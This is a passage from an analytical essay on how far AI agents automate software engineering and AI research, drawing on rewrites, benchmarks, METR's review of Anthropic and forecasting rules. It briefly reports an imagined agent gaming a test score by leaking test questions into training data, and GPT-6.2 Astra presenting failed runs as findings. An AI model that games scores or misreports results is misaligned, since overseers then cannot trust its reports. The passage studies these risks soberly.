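debug_assert!(add_file(name));  // Rust
```

Both lines add a file to a list and check that this worked. But Rust drops the whole second line from the version that users receive, so Bun stopped adding the file in that version, though the developers' own version still worked. The team fixed all 19 regressions, and Sumner counted 128 older bugs that the new version fixed.

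### GitHub's Copilot runtime

GitHub took a more gradual approach when it moved the runtime for Copilot, its AI coding assistant, from the programming language TypeScript to Rust. The runtime manages the assistant's sessions, tools and calls to AI models. Toub (2026), who led the move, describes it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*. The team replaced one component at a time and published 135 releases along the way, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026).

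| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| New Rust code | About 780,000 lines | Over 800,000 lines |
| Time | 11 days | 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of AI use | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Estimate without agents | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for a year or two |
| Method | Everything at once | 128 separate changes |

GitHub promoted the migration as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, called that true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections to other software. Toub spent roughly three weeks of working time on it, by his own account. Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, quotes Toub as saying that the rest of the team kept adding features in the meantime.

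No person read all 800,000 lines. GitHub relied on automated tests and on people reviewing the changes, as InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reported.

### What the old programs supplied

Both projects sped up by far more than the factor of 1.2 that Brooks's schedule would allow if coding took no time. The rest of that schedule is planning and testing, but Bun's team had already written the tests and, over the previous five years, settled what the program should do. Most of what remained was coding and debugging, which the agents could do.

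Engineer's Codex also argued that an existing application serves as a specification, although agents tend to miss its hidden behavior. If an agent doesn't know what Bun should do with a damaged file, it can read the old code or run the old program. *A line-by-line translation of the OCaml runtime from C to Rust* describes a similar project, in which a person steered the agents and used the original tests unchanged.

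The rewrites are therefore good evidence that agents can find and use existing information, the lack of which had stopped many earlier tools. They are much weaker evidence about cases where the information doesn't exist yet, such as the rule for a company's first Sunday night shift. They also provide little evidence about slow organizations, since Sumner could decide to rewrite Bun, choose the method and approve the result himself.

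### Requirements: the Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests how agents handle new work, using 240 projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, any files the freelancer needed, and the finished work. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours, and the mean was 28.9 hours.

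Agents received the brief and the files. Three people then compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its new model scored 41.3%, while its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

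Mazeika and colleagues sorted the problems they found in 2025 into four groups. One piece of work could have several.

| Problem | Share of agents' work affected |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In another case, a house looked different from one picture to the next. The agents often couldn't check their own work, especially when that meant watching a video or playing a game. These failures are weak evidence of why newer agents fail, because the best score has since risen more than sixteenfold.

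None of the four groups involves misunderstanding what the client wanted, partly because of how the researchers chose and prepared the projects. They left out work that required talking to the client or belonging to a team, and they asked freelancers for clarification when a brief was incomplete. They also left out back-end development, the part of software that users don't see, because it was hard to evaluate. An agent could therefore score 100% without helping a client decide how the software should handle a case like a 90-hour timesheet.

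The index also makes checking an agent's work look easy. Evaluators needed only 11.4 minutes on average to judge whether an agent had succeeded, but they could compare its work with a freelancer's finished version, which a client with a new project wouldn't have.

Engineer's Codex argued that new software is harder for agents than a rewrite because nobody can say in advance exactly what would count as success. A team may not know how a screen should feel or whether a feature should exist until people have tried it. But agents make ideas quicker to try. The writer, who works on a widely used AI agent, described testing old ideas that had never been worth the time, and said a few of them had substantially improved the product within a week.

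Agents have thus removed part of the requirements problem. They can read a brief, fill in much of what it leaves out, and build versions for people to react to. But neither the rewrites nor the index measured whether an agent notices when two clients want different things, or asks about the conflict before building the program.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Unlike tests, which cover only the inputs someone tried, a proof that a program meets its specification covers every possible input. Such proofs used to take too much expert work for most projects. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

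In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, and a program can check them automatically.

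The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see if any make it crash. For example, if a payroll system uses a library to read timesheet files, a fuzz test might try ten million damaged files. Claude had to prove that no file below a certain size could cause a crash.

The project automatically converted the existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, so nobody had to write a new specification for each library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for 239 entry points into the libraries and inputs under 64 megabytes, the program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs assume a particular model of the processor and operating system.

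This property was easy to choose because almost nobody wants a program to crash. But it doesn't cover most of what a particular program is meant to do. A payroll program that puts the Sunday night shift in the wrong week can run without crashing and still pay people the wrong amount. To rule that out, someone would have to state the overtime rule formally and make sure it was the right one.

The project included one stronger result. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data compression program, conforms to the published standard for the format. Here too, people had settled the requirements long before.

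Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argued in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easy to produce, the main difficulty becomes choosing what to prove and how to model the system. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still needed, but Brooks had made much the same point in 1986. Keles (2026) is very optimistic about formal verification, but cautioned in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things when they call a program "verified", and that such programs can still have bugs.

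AI systems may be able to help with the specification too. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tests four ways of using language models to find bugs that break a program's unwritten rules and rarely cause a crash, and reports that the simplest worked best. For example, a payroll program might let employees approve their own timesheets. To find that bug, a model has to infer that employees shouldn't approve their own pay. It can probably do this because most companies agree on that rule, but it can't infer an overtime rule that the director and the union are still negotiating.

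### Architecture that is easier to change

Architecture includes the decisions that are hard to change later, so when a tool makes changes easier, fewer decisions count as architecture. Sumner wrote that until recently, the choice of programming language was a one-way decision for a project like Bun. Price Waterhouse made a similar decision in New Jersey when it chose IDEAL, and it was still rewriting the slow programs months after the system failed. With today's agents and good tests, the same repair might take days.

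Making code easier to write also changes which designs make sense. For years, Shopify built its mobile apps with React Native, which lets a company use much of the same code on iPhones and Android phones. Engineer's Codex reports that the company is now moving to separate code for each kind of phone because it decided the better performance was worth the work of maintaining two versions.

People still made the main architectural decisions in these projects. Sumner decided to keep Bun's structure, and Toub's team chose Rust so that other programs could include the Copilot runtime directly. An agent might have recommended the same choices, but these projects didn't test that.

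Some decisions also remain hard to change because other people rely on them. When Mark Downie began moving his blogging software to a new platform in 2017, old web addresses had to keep working and users had to be able to log in with their existing passwords. Downie noted that an agent could now write that code much faster. It still couldn't drop the old addresses without breaking other people's links. Brooks called this kind of difficulty "conformity."

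In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, the software engineering researcher Arie van Deursen discussed a Microsoft job advertisement with the goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". He called it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers could modernize a system of several million lines within months. Sumner has since beaten Microsoft's target rate, with 535,496 lines in 11 days, or about 1.5 million a month. But Bun had its original author, a recent codebase and more than a million automatic checks. Van Deursen was thinking of old systems in governments and banks, many of which have none of these.

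It is also too early to know how well the new code will age. The compiler in Naur's example took about ten years to be ruined, and the Rust version of Bun is seven months old. Sumner's team has kept working on it, completing 11 rounds of security review by July and fuzz testing it constantly. Agents find many of the problems and propose repairs, which people review. If agents keep getting better, they may be able to repair bad code faster than earlier agents produced it, but no study has followed a large agent-written program long enough to find out.

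### What developers know about their own code

In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial that seemed to show the importance of tacit knowledge (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

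The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. Becker and colleagues identified several likely reasons, including that the AI systems did not have or use the developers' unwritten knowledge of their own projects.

METR began a larger trial later that year and reported on it in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

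METR considered these estimates unreliable because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. They held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand, probably the ones where AI would have helped most, so the true gain was probably larger. Both trials also used much weaker AI systems than today's, so the slowdown of early 2025 is out of date. The gap between what the developers believed and what happened is still a good reason to be careful with people's own estimates, including those for Bun and Copilot.

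Another METR study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), asked open-source maintainers to review code written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. All of the code had passed automatic tests, but they would have rejected about half of it. They objected to the quality of some of the code, and found that some of it broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the problem. Tests rarely check some of the standards they applied, such as how code in a particular project should look.

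The Bun rewrite shows one way to give agents such knowledge. Sumner knew how his team handled memory in Zig, and he talked it through with Claude to produce a written guide for the agents. When the agents did something he disliked, he changed their instructions so that every later agent would avoid it. For example, when some agents wrote long comments to excuse awkward workarounds, he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

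Naur would have pointed out that Sumner's team already understood Bun. They kept that understanding useful by making the Rust code resemble the Zig code. A harder test would be to have agents take over a program whose programmers had all left, and then extend it for several years.

### Is history repeating itself?

Thomas thought that companies replacing programmers with AI were forgetting what the industry had learned in the 1980s and 1990s. At the time, many projects followed the "waterfall" method, in which one group wrote the requirements, another turned them into a design, and others wrote and tested the code. Small errors in the first documents grew at every step, and nobody noticed them until the end. In a 1995 survey by the Standish Group, almost a third of projects were canceled and only one in six finished on time and within budget.

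According to Thomas, the projects that succeeded had people who talked to one another and didn't follow instructions that were obviously wrong. Later methods formalized this by having teams work in small steps and show the results to users. He feared that companies would now remove the people who did this work. A customer would describe a need badly, AI would build it as described, and the customer would accept the result without understanding it. AI-written tests wouldn't help, since they would contain the same misunderstanding.

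The evidence from 2026 supports the part about tests, since agents did best when the tests came from somewhere else, such as five years of work on Bun. It gives weaker support to the comparison with the waterfall method, which failed largely because users waited months or years to see a program. An agent can show them one in minutes, and it can also question a mistake in its instructions, as Thomas's programmers did. His warning applies most to customers who accept the first version, and to faults that customers can't see, such as a missing security check.

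Steve Newman, who helped create the program that became Google Docs, argued in *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* (late 2025) that forecasters underestimate large projects when they divide them into tasks and ask whether AI can do each one. A programmer learns something from each task about the code, the data or the best way to test them, and after 20 tasks may rethink the whole approach. These lessons are lost if a separate agent does each task and then forgets it.

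Newman compared two of his own projects. Three people built the first version of Google Docs in four months, solving problems as they came up. His later company, Scalyr, spent about 100 person-years on a system for analyzing logs from large web applications. The team had to find single changes that would prevent whole categories of faults, and halfway through, the company lost its largest customer and had to choose a new direction. Newman said his younger self could not have managed the Scalyr project, so he doubted that an AI system able to do one-year projects would be ready for much larger ones.

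He then made a rough forecast from METR's measurements of the tasks that AI systems could complete half the time. In late 2025, these were tasks that took a person about two hours, and that length was doubling every seven months. Getting from two hours to 100 person-years takes between 16 and 17 doublings, so AI systems would reach tasks of that size around 2035. If the length doubled every four months, as some of the data suggested, they would get there in the early 2030s.

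Sumner estimated the Bun rewrite at three person-years of work. Even on Newman's faster trend, AI systems would not have been able to complete a project of that size until about 2029. The rewrite isn't a fair test of the forecast, because METR measured what AI systems could do alone, whereas Sumner supervised the agents throughout. The project also divided unusually well into 1,448 files, many of which the agents could work on at the same time.

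The rewrite answers part of Newman's argument. He was right that somebody has to learn from one task to the next, and on Bun that was mostly Sumner, who noticed patterns in the agents' mistakes and changed how they worked. But the 64 agents didn't need to remember anything, because they could read the lessons in a shared guide. Nothing in the project resembled Scalyr's search for a new direction, so the rewrite doesn't address that part of his argument.

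The forecast for AI research depends on how large its projects are. A reader who does research on language models told Newman that the average project in the field takes three or four months, and that even major ones rarely take more than nine. The reader expected AI systems to be able to automate medium-sized projects, which now take two or three researchers three to six months, by 2028. Those projects require 0.5 to 1.5 person-years of work, about as much as Newman's first project and much less than Scalyr.

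## AI research at the laboratories: what is automated and what people still decide

Many AI research projects are small enough for today's agents to attempt. But they require decisions that the Bun rewrite didn't, because no old program shows what the result should be. Many of these decisions resemble the ones that earlier tools left to people. AI laboratories can test their decisions more easily than a payroll team can, but their experiments require scarce, expensive chips.

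### How the old bottlenecks carry over

Suppose a laboratory hopes to make its next model cheaper to run on long documents by using sparse attention, which relates each word to only some of the others. The project has a counterpart for each of the main bottlenecks in ordinary software:

| Ordinary software | AI research | In the sparse attention project |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Objectives, and the evaluations that test whether a model meets them | How much accuracy to give up for a lower cost, and accuracy at what |
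| Architecture | The research agenda and the design of the system | Whether to build the next large model around sparse attention |
| Tacit knowledge | Research taste | Suspecting that a poor result comes from a bug |

The goal "cheaper without losing accuracy" is about as vague as the instruction "pay overtime". A model might find any sentence in a 300-page contract but fail to detect that a clause on page 12 cancels one on page 280. Someone has to decide whether that failure matters and choose a test that would reveal it. The design is also hard to change later, because the laboratory may have to retrain the model.

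The researchers can settle most of these questions among themselves. A research team can agree on a test of accuracy in an afternoon, while a team writing payroll software may wait weeks for the finance director and the union to agree on how to treat the Sunday night shift. Customers will eventually judge the model, but most experiments don't involve them.

A program can also score many of the results. For example, it can give the new model thousands of questions about long documents and calculate the share the model answers correctly. An agent can therefore make a change, check the score and try again without human help. The payroll team has no such score for whether its rules suit the company.

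A model's test score can rise for the wrong reasons. One of the researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 imagined telling an agent to raise a model's score on a test from 75% to 80% and leaving it to work out how. The agent might improve the training data, but it might also add close copies of the test questions to that data, which would raise the score without making the model better at anything else. Even without such copying, the test may not represent the work the model is meant to do. If every document in the test is ten pages long, sparse attention may do well on the test and badly on longer contracts.

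Computing power is the other large difference, since one experiment on a large model can occupy many chips for days. Research taste, the ability to choose good experiments, therefore matters more as coding gets faster. Suppose agents can prepare 100 experiments a week but the chips can run only ten. Coding the experiments faster then gains nothing. But if better taste raises the share of experiments that give useful results from one in ten to two in ten, the team gets twice as many useful results from the same chips.

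### What researchers expected in 2024

All eight researchers Owen interviewed expected engineering tasks, such as coding and debugging, to drive the automation of AI research over the next five years. They disagreed about how much automation to expect. Two expected that by 2029 agents would run experiments from plain-language descriptions, two expected only modest help, and the other four fell in between. One interviewee considered a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit.

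Six of the eight doubted that AI would soon be able to complete tasks like the sparse attention experiment without help. Two years later, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI relied on its own measurements, but the description is close to what the two optimists had expected by 2029.

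OpenAI's researchers still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. They now write code faster and run more experiments. The company doesn't expect overall progress to speed up as much as those two activities, because research has many other possible bottlenecks.

The interviewees named five things AI systems would have to improve at: reliability, open-ended planning, using long contexts, deep reasoning and novelty. One doubted that AI systems could invent new training methods, because they had mostly done things people had done before. Another possible obstacle was that researchers might need to know the details of their own code, much as Naur believed programmers did.

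### Counting the work that AI does

Epoch AI rated each task on its 2026 list from 0 to 5 by how far current AI systems automate it. At level 2, AI speeds up parts of a task while a person does most of the work and reviews everything. At level 3, AI does large pieces under close direction. At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. At level 5, the task needs little or no human involvement.

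The ratings are the researchers' own judgments. They divided tasks that involve taste more finely than others, because people disagree about how well AI does them. They also warned that some tasks could disappear rather than be automated. For example, people write memos to tell colleagues about results, but AI systems may have other ways to share them.

A forecaster also can't use the share of tasks that AI leads as *p* in Amdahl's law, because *p* is a share of time. If AI led 50 of 60 tasks but the other ten filled half of the researchers' time, the speedup would be at most a factor of two.

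Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude made over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's October article *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. For AI R&D as a whole, Anthropic's figure is the 26% mentioned earlier, which is the share of the work that Claude led under human supervision in August, up from below 1% in February.

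Anthropic's own models rated how much of the work Claude had led. Their ratings may be too high, since Epoch AI has found that models prefer their own output to better work by people. The cutoff for counting a task as led by Claude can also exaggerate a change. If many tasks were just below it, a modest improvement could move a lot of them above it at once.

The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also proposes measuring how well companies oversee their agents and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company and monitor such figures.

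### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff studied Anthropic from inside the company for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the work.

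METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. METR's central estimate was that this number rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had before.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
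|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR suggested that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than those of other companies. The result also depends on the scale of the index, because a ten-point gain may not represent the same improvement for a strong model as for a weak one.

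Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a different explanation, in which there was one jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. METR's access to unreleased models mattered because those models are much harder to reconcile with that explanation.

A faster pace might have causes other than AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but noted that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) suggests that one such factor may have been a period of easier progress, for instance through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores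 on its own attempts.

Comparing METR's estimate with Anthropic's 26% suggests that AI also speeds up work that people lead. If progress doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the 26% of work that Claude led had taken no time, by Amdahl's law the whole would be only 1.35 times as fast. To reach 1.8, the other 74% would also have to go about 1.3 times as fast. This is only a rough check, because a share of the work may not equal a share of the time, and doing research twice as fast may not produce twice the progress.

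### What Anthropic removed

Outsiders can't examine most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic told them it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

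METR publicly reports that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, the material Anthropic removed included the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to take this important finding on trust.

METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration, so they are less likely to have read the data to fit their beliefs. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had also expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

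Davidson argued that a doubling that came mainly from more research labor rules out the strongest claims that a lack of computing power would hold research back from the start. Computing power could still run short later, once agents propose many more experiments than the chips can run. Some new algorithms may also appear only when laboratories train larger models.

The doubling matters for Anthropic's own safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the policy has a threshold, which is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

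Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

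Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold for a doubling. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so the data alone could not establish whether the true figure was above or below 2.

### Google's two accounts

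*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's October safety report on the model of that name, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is automating some components of the work, with people still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that the laboratory's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

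Google's coding figures look much like Anthropic's. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI writes over 75% of the laboratory's production code. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement, about 75%, rose from 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. If the 91% and 88% figures describe the same set of changes, at least 79% of the changes involved both heavy use of AI and repeated help from people. Seeing only one of these figures could lead a forecaster to greatly overestimate or underestimate how much of the coding AI has taken over.

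A month later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression, telling the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and faster releases. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI systems help the researchers design models, adjust settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu said people would continue to oversee the process, and did not claim that it runs by itself.

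The two accounts can both be true. If AI research gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas, AI could be a major reason progress stayed steady instead of slowing down. The release dates don't show whether research sped up, because a company can release four related models in five weeks after working on them for much longer. An executive describing a successful run of products also has reason to emphasize what is new, while the company might have to add safeguards if its safety report found acceleration.

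Google and Anthropic use different indexes, and Anthropic may also have changed how it works more than Google has. AI writes most of the code at both companies, but only one has measured a large acceleration in progress, so the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much it speeds up research.

### Tests of research taste

Research taste is hard to test because researchers often learn only months or years later whether an idea was good. A small benchmark, TastyBench, used citations as a proxy for the quality of an idea. It started with 200 papers from early 2024 on training language models by reinforcement learning, kept the 38 that proposed better algorithms for mathematics, coding and reasoning, and ranked them by how quickly each gained citations over its first 15 months.

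A language model then reduced each paper to its core idea. Other models compared these ideas in pairs and chose the more promising one. The researchers used the choices to calculate a ranking, much as chess organizations rate players from their games, and compared it with the ranking by citations. A model with good taste should rank the ideas that later became influential near the top.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all judged the ideas poorly, as did weaker models. Longer summaries of the methods did not help much. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could read each paper's full introduction and methods, the correlation between the two rankings reached 0.525, where 1 would be a perfect match. But those sections often discuss the results, so the model was no longer judging the ideas in advance.

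The researchers had no scores from people for comparison, so they could not conclude that the models had worse taste than human researchers. Citations are also a doubtful measure, because a paper may become popular for its famous authors or convenient software. The models are about a year old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

In a more direct test, Anthropic took difficult points in real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of what to do next with the human researcher's. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports results of 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, but describes them both as how often Claude made the better choice and as how often it matched the researcher's judgment. On the first reading, Claude went from level with the researchers to clearly ahead within five months. On the second, the 36% of April choices that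 didn't match could have been better or worse than the researcher's.

Either way, the test covered decisions within a project someone had already chosen. A researcher can make all of those decisions well and still spend six months on a question that doesn't matter. TastyBench came closer to testing the choice of question, but its measure of success was much weaker.

### Epoch AI tries to automate its own work

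In 2026 Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Its researchers graded the results against a list of requirements for each task, applying the same standards they use for human employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

In October, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgment. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

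One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes was the kind that Owen's interviewee had worried about in 2024. While running a small experiment on other AI models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, which would have misled anyone who trusted the report, even though the code ran and the numbers were real.

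Hong and colleagues also removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch now automates part of that work. Removing the task makes sense in a test of what remains to be automated, but it lowers the average score. Similarly, people stopped calling compilers "automatic programming" once they worked.

The next round, in November, tested six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings.

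These weaknesses are close to what people mean by a lack of research taste, and they appeared in some of the strongest models available. But scores are rising quickly. If the two rounds are comparable, the best average score rose from 65% (GPT-6.2 Astra) to 82% (Claude Fable 5.2) in about a month.

Epoch's work also differs from a laboratory's. Epoch publishes reports for outside readers, so an agent doing that work has to predict what they will find important and clear. An agent at a laboratory can more often measure whether its change improved a model.

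### The cheapest way to connect a network

The strongest evidence that AI can supply original ideas comes from mathematics and theoretical computer science. On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, solving a problem that had been open for decades.

Suppose a company wants to connect 1,000 offices by cable and knows the price of every possible link. The minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects them all. One simple method sorts the links by price and adds them from the cheapest up, skipping any link between offices that are already connected. This always works, but with general methods of sorting, twice as many links take slightly more than twice as long. The new algorithm takes linear time, so twice as many links take about twice as long. An earlier linear-time method relied on random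 choices, but the new one doesn't need them.

In a November 2026 blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted the three researchers' account of their work. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers verified, simplified and clarified the result.

Owen's interviewees named novelty as one obstacle, and this result shows that AI can overcome it in at least one field. The result also meets Parnas's standard for automatic programming, because people stated the problem and the machine found the method of solution.

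However, the problem suited AI unusually well. Its specification fits in one sentence, and nobody disputes what counts as an answer. Computer scientists had also long considered it worth solving, so choosing it required no judgment from the model.

Proof is also a much better test than most of those available in AI research. A correct proof shows that the algorithm works and how its running time grows, for networks of every size, without anyone having to run it. An AI system can try thousands of approaches and discard each one when a step fails, using chips only for its own reasoning. The team working on sparse attention has no such guarantee, and may have to train a large model to find out whether its method works at that scale.

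Some tasks in AI research come close to these conditions. If an engineer wants ordinary attention to run faster on a particular chip, an agent can check that the new code gives the same results as the old and measure its speed. Each attempt may need only minutes on one chip. Sparse attention changes the results. An agent can measure by how much, but someone still has to decide whether the reduction in computation is worth the change.

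## What the record implies for forecasts of automated AI research

AI systems have begun to do design work that earlier tools left to people. A forecaster still has to decide how much weight to give those earlier tools, which repeatedly fell short of what their sellers promised. The simplest method is to count how often the tools succeeded, without considering how they worked.

### Counting successes and failures

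Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, estimates the chance that the next attempt at something will succeed when we know only how earlier attempts turned out:

chance of success = (successes + 1)/(trials + 2)

The rule starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

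None of the five approaches, from automatic programming to model-driven engineering, took over software design. Five failures give the next attempt a 1/7 chance of success, or about 14%. Fortran arguably counts as a separate attempt, and as a success, because it let many scientists write programs without hiring a programmer. One success in six attempts raises the estimate to 2/8, or 25%.

Other ways of counting give very different answers:

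| What counts as a trial and a success | Successes | Trials | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five approaches; success means taking over design | 0 | 5 | 14% |
| The same five, plus Fortran as a success | 1 | 6 | 25% |
| The same six; success means letting some non-programmers write useful programs | 4 | 6 | 63% |
| All five failures as a single trial | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| Each year from 1954 to 2025 | 0 | 72 | 1.4% for the next year, 12% for the next ten |

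The successes in the third row are Fortran, database reporting tools, spreadsheets and modeling tools for control engineers. The fourth row makes sense if the tools failed for one shared reason, such as having only the information someone had entered. The last row extends the rule to several trials. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

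The rule offers no way to choose between these rows. It also treats a CASE tool and a coding agent as equally likely to succeed, although only the agent can look for missing information. And the estimates are about taking over design, while AI research could go twice as fast with people still making the main decisions.

Direct evidence about current systems should therefore count for more, and Bayes' rule shows how quickly it can change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 1/7 chance that AI will eventually take over design, which is odds of 1 to 6. The forecaster then sees evidence that is four times as likely if AI will take over design as it is if AI will stall. The odds become 4 to 6, a chance of 40%. If the evidence is ten times as likely, the chance becomes 63%.

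AI writing most of a company's code barely changes the odds that AI research will be automated, because that would happen whether or not it will be. Earlier tools also took over a lot of coding and then stalled. An original algorithm from an AI system is much better evidence, since no earlier tool came close to producing one. Past failures are more useful for telling weak evidence from strong than for setting the starting odds.

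### Progress that speeds itself up

The boldest forecasts depend on a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software and the better software then does more research. Earlier technologies had similar loops. As Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, better computer chips run better tools for designing chips. But people did most of the work in those loops, so a better tool sped up only part of the next round of improvement.

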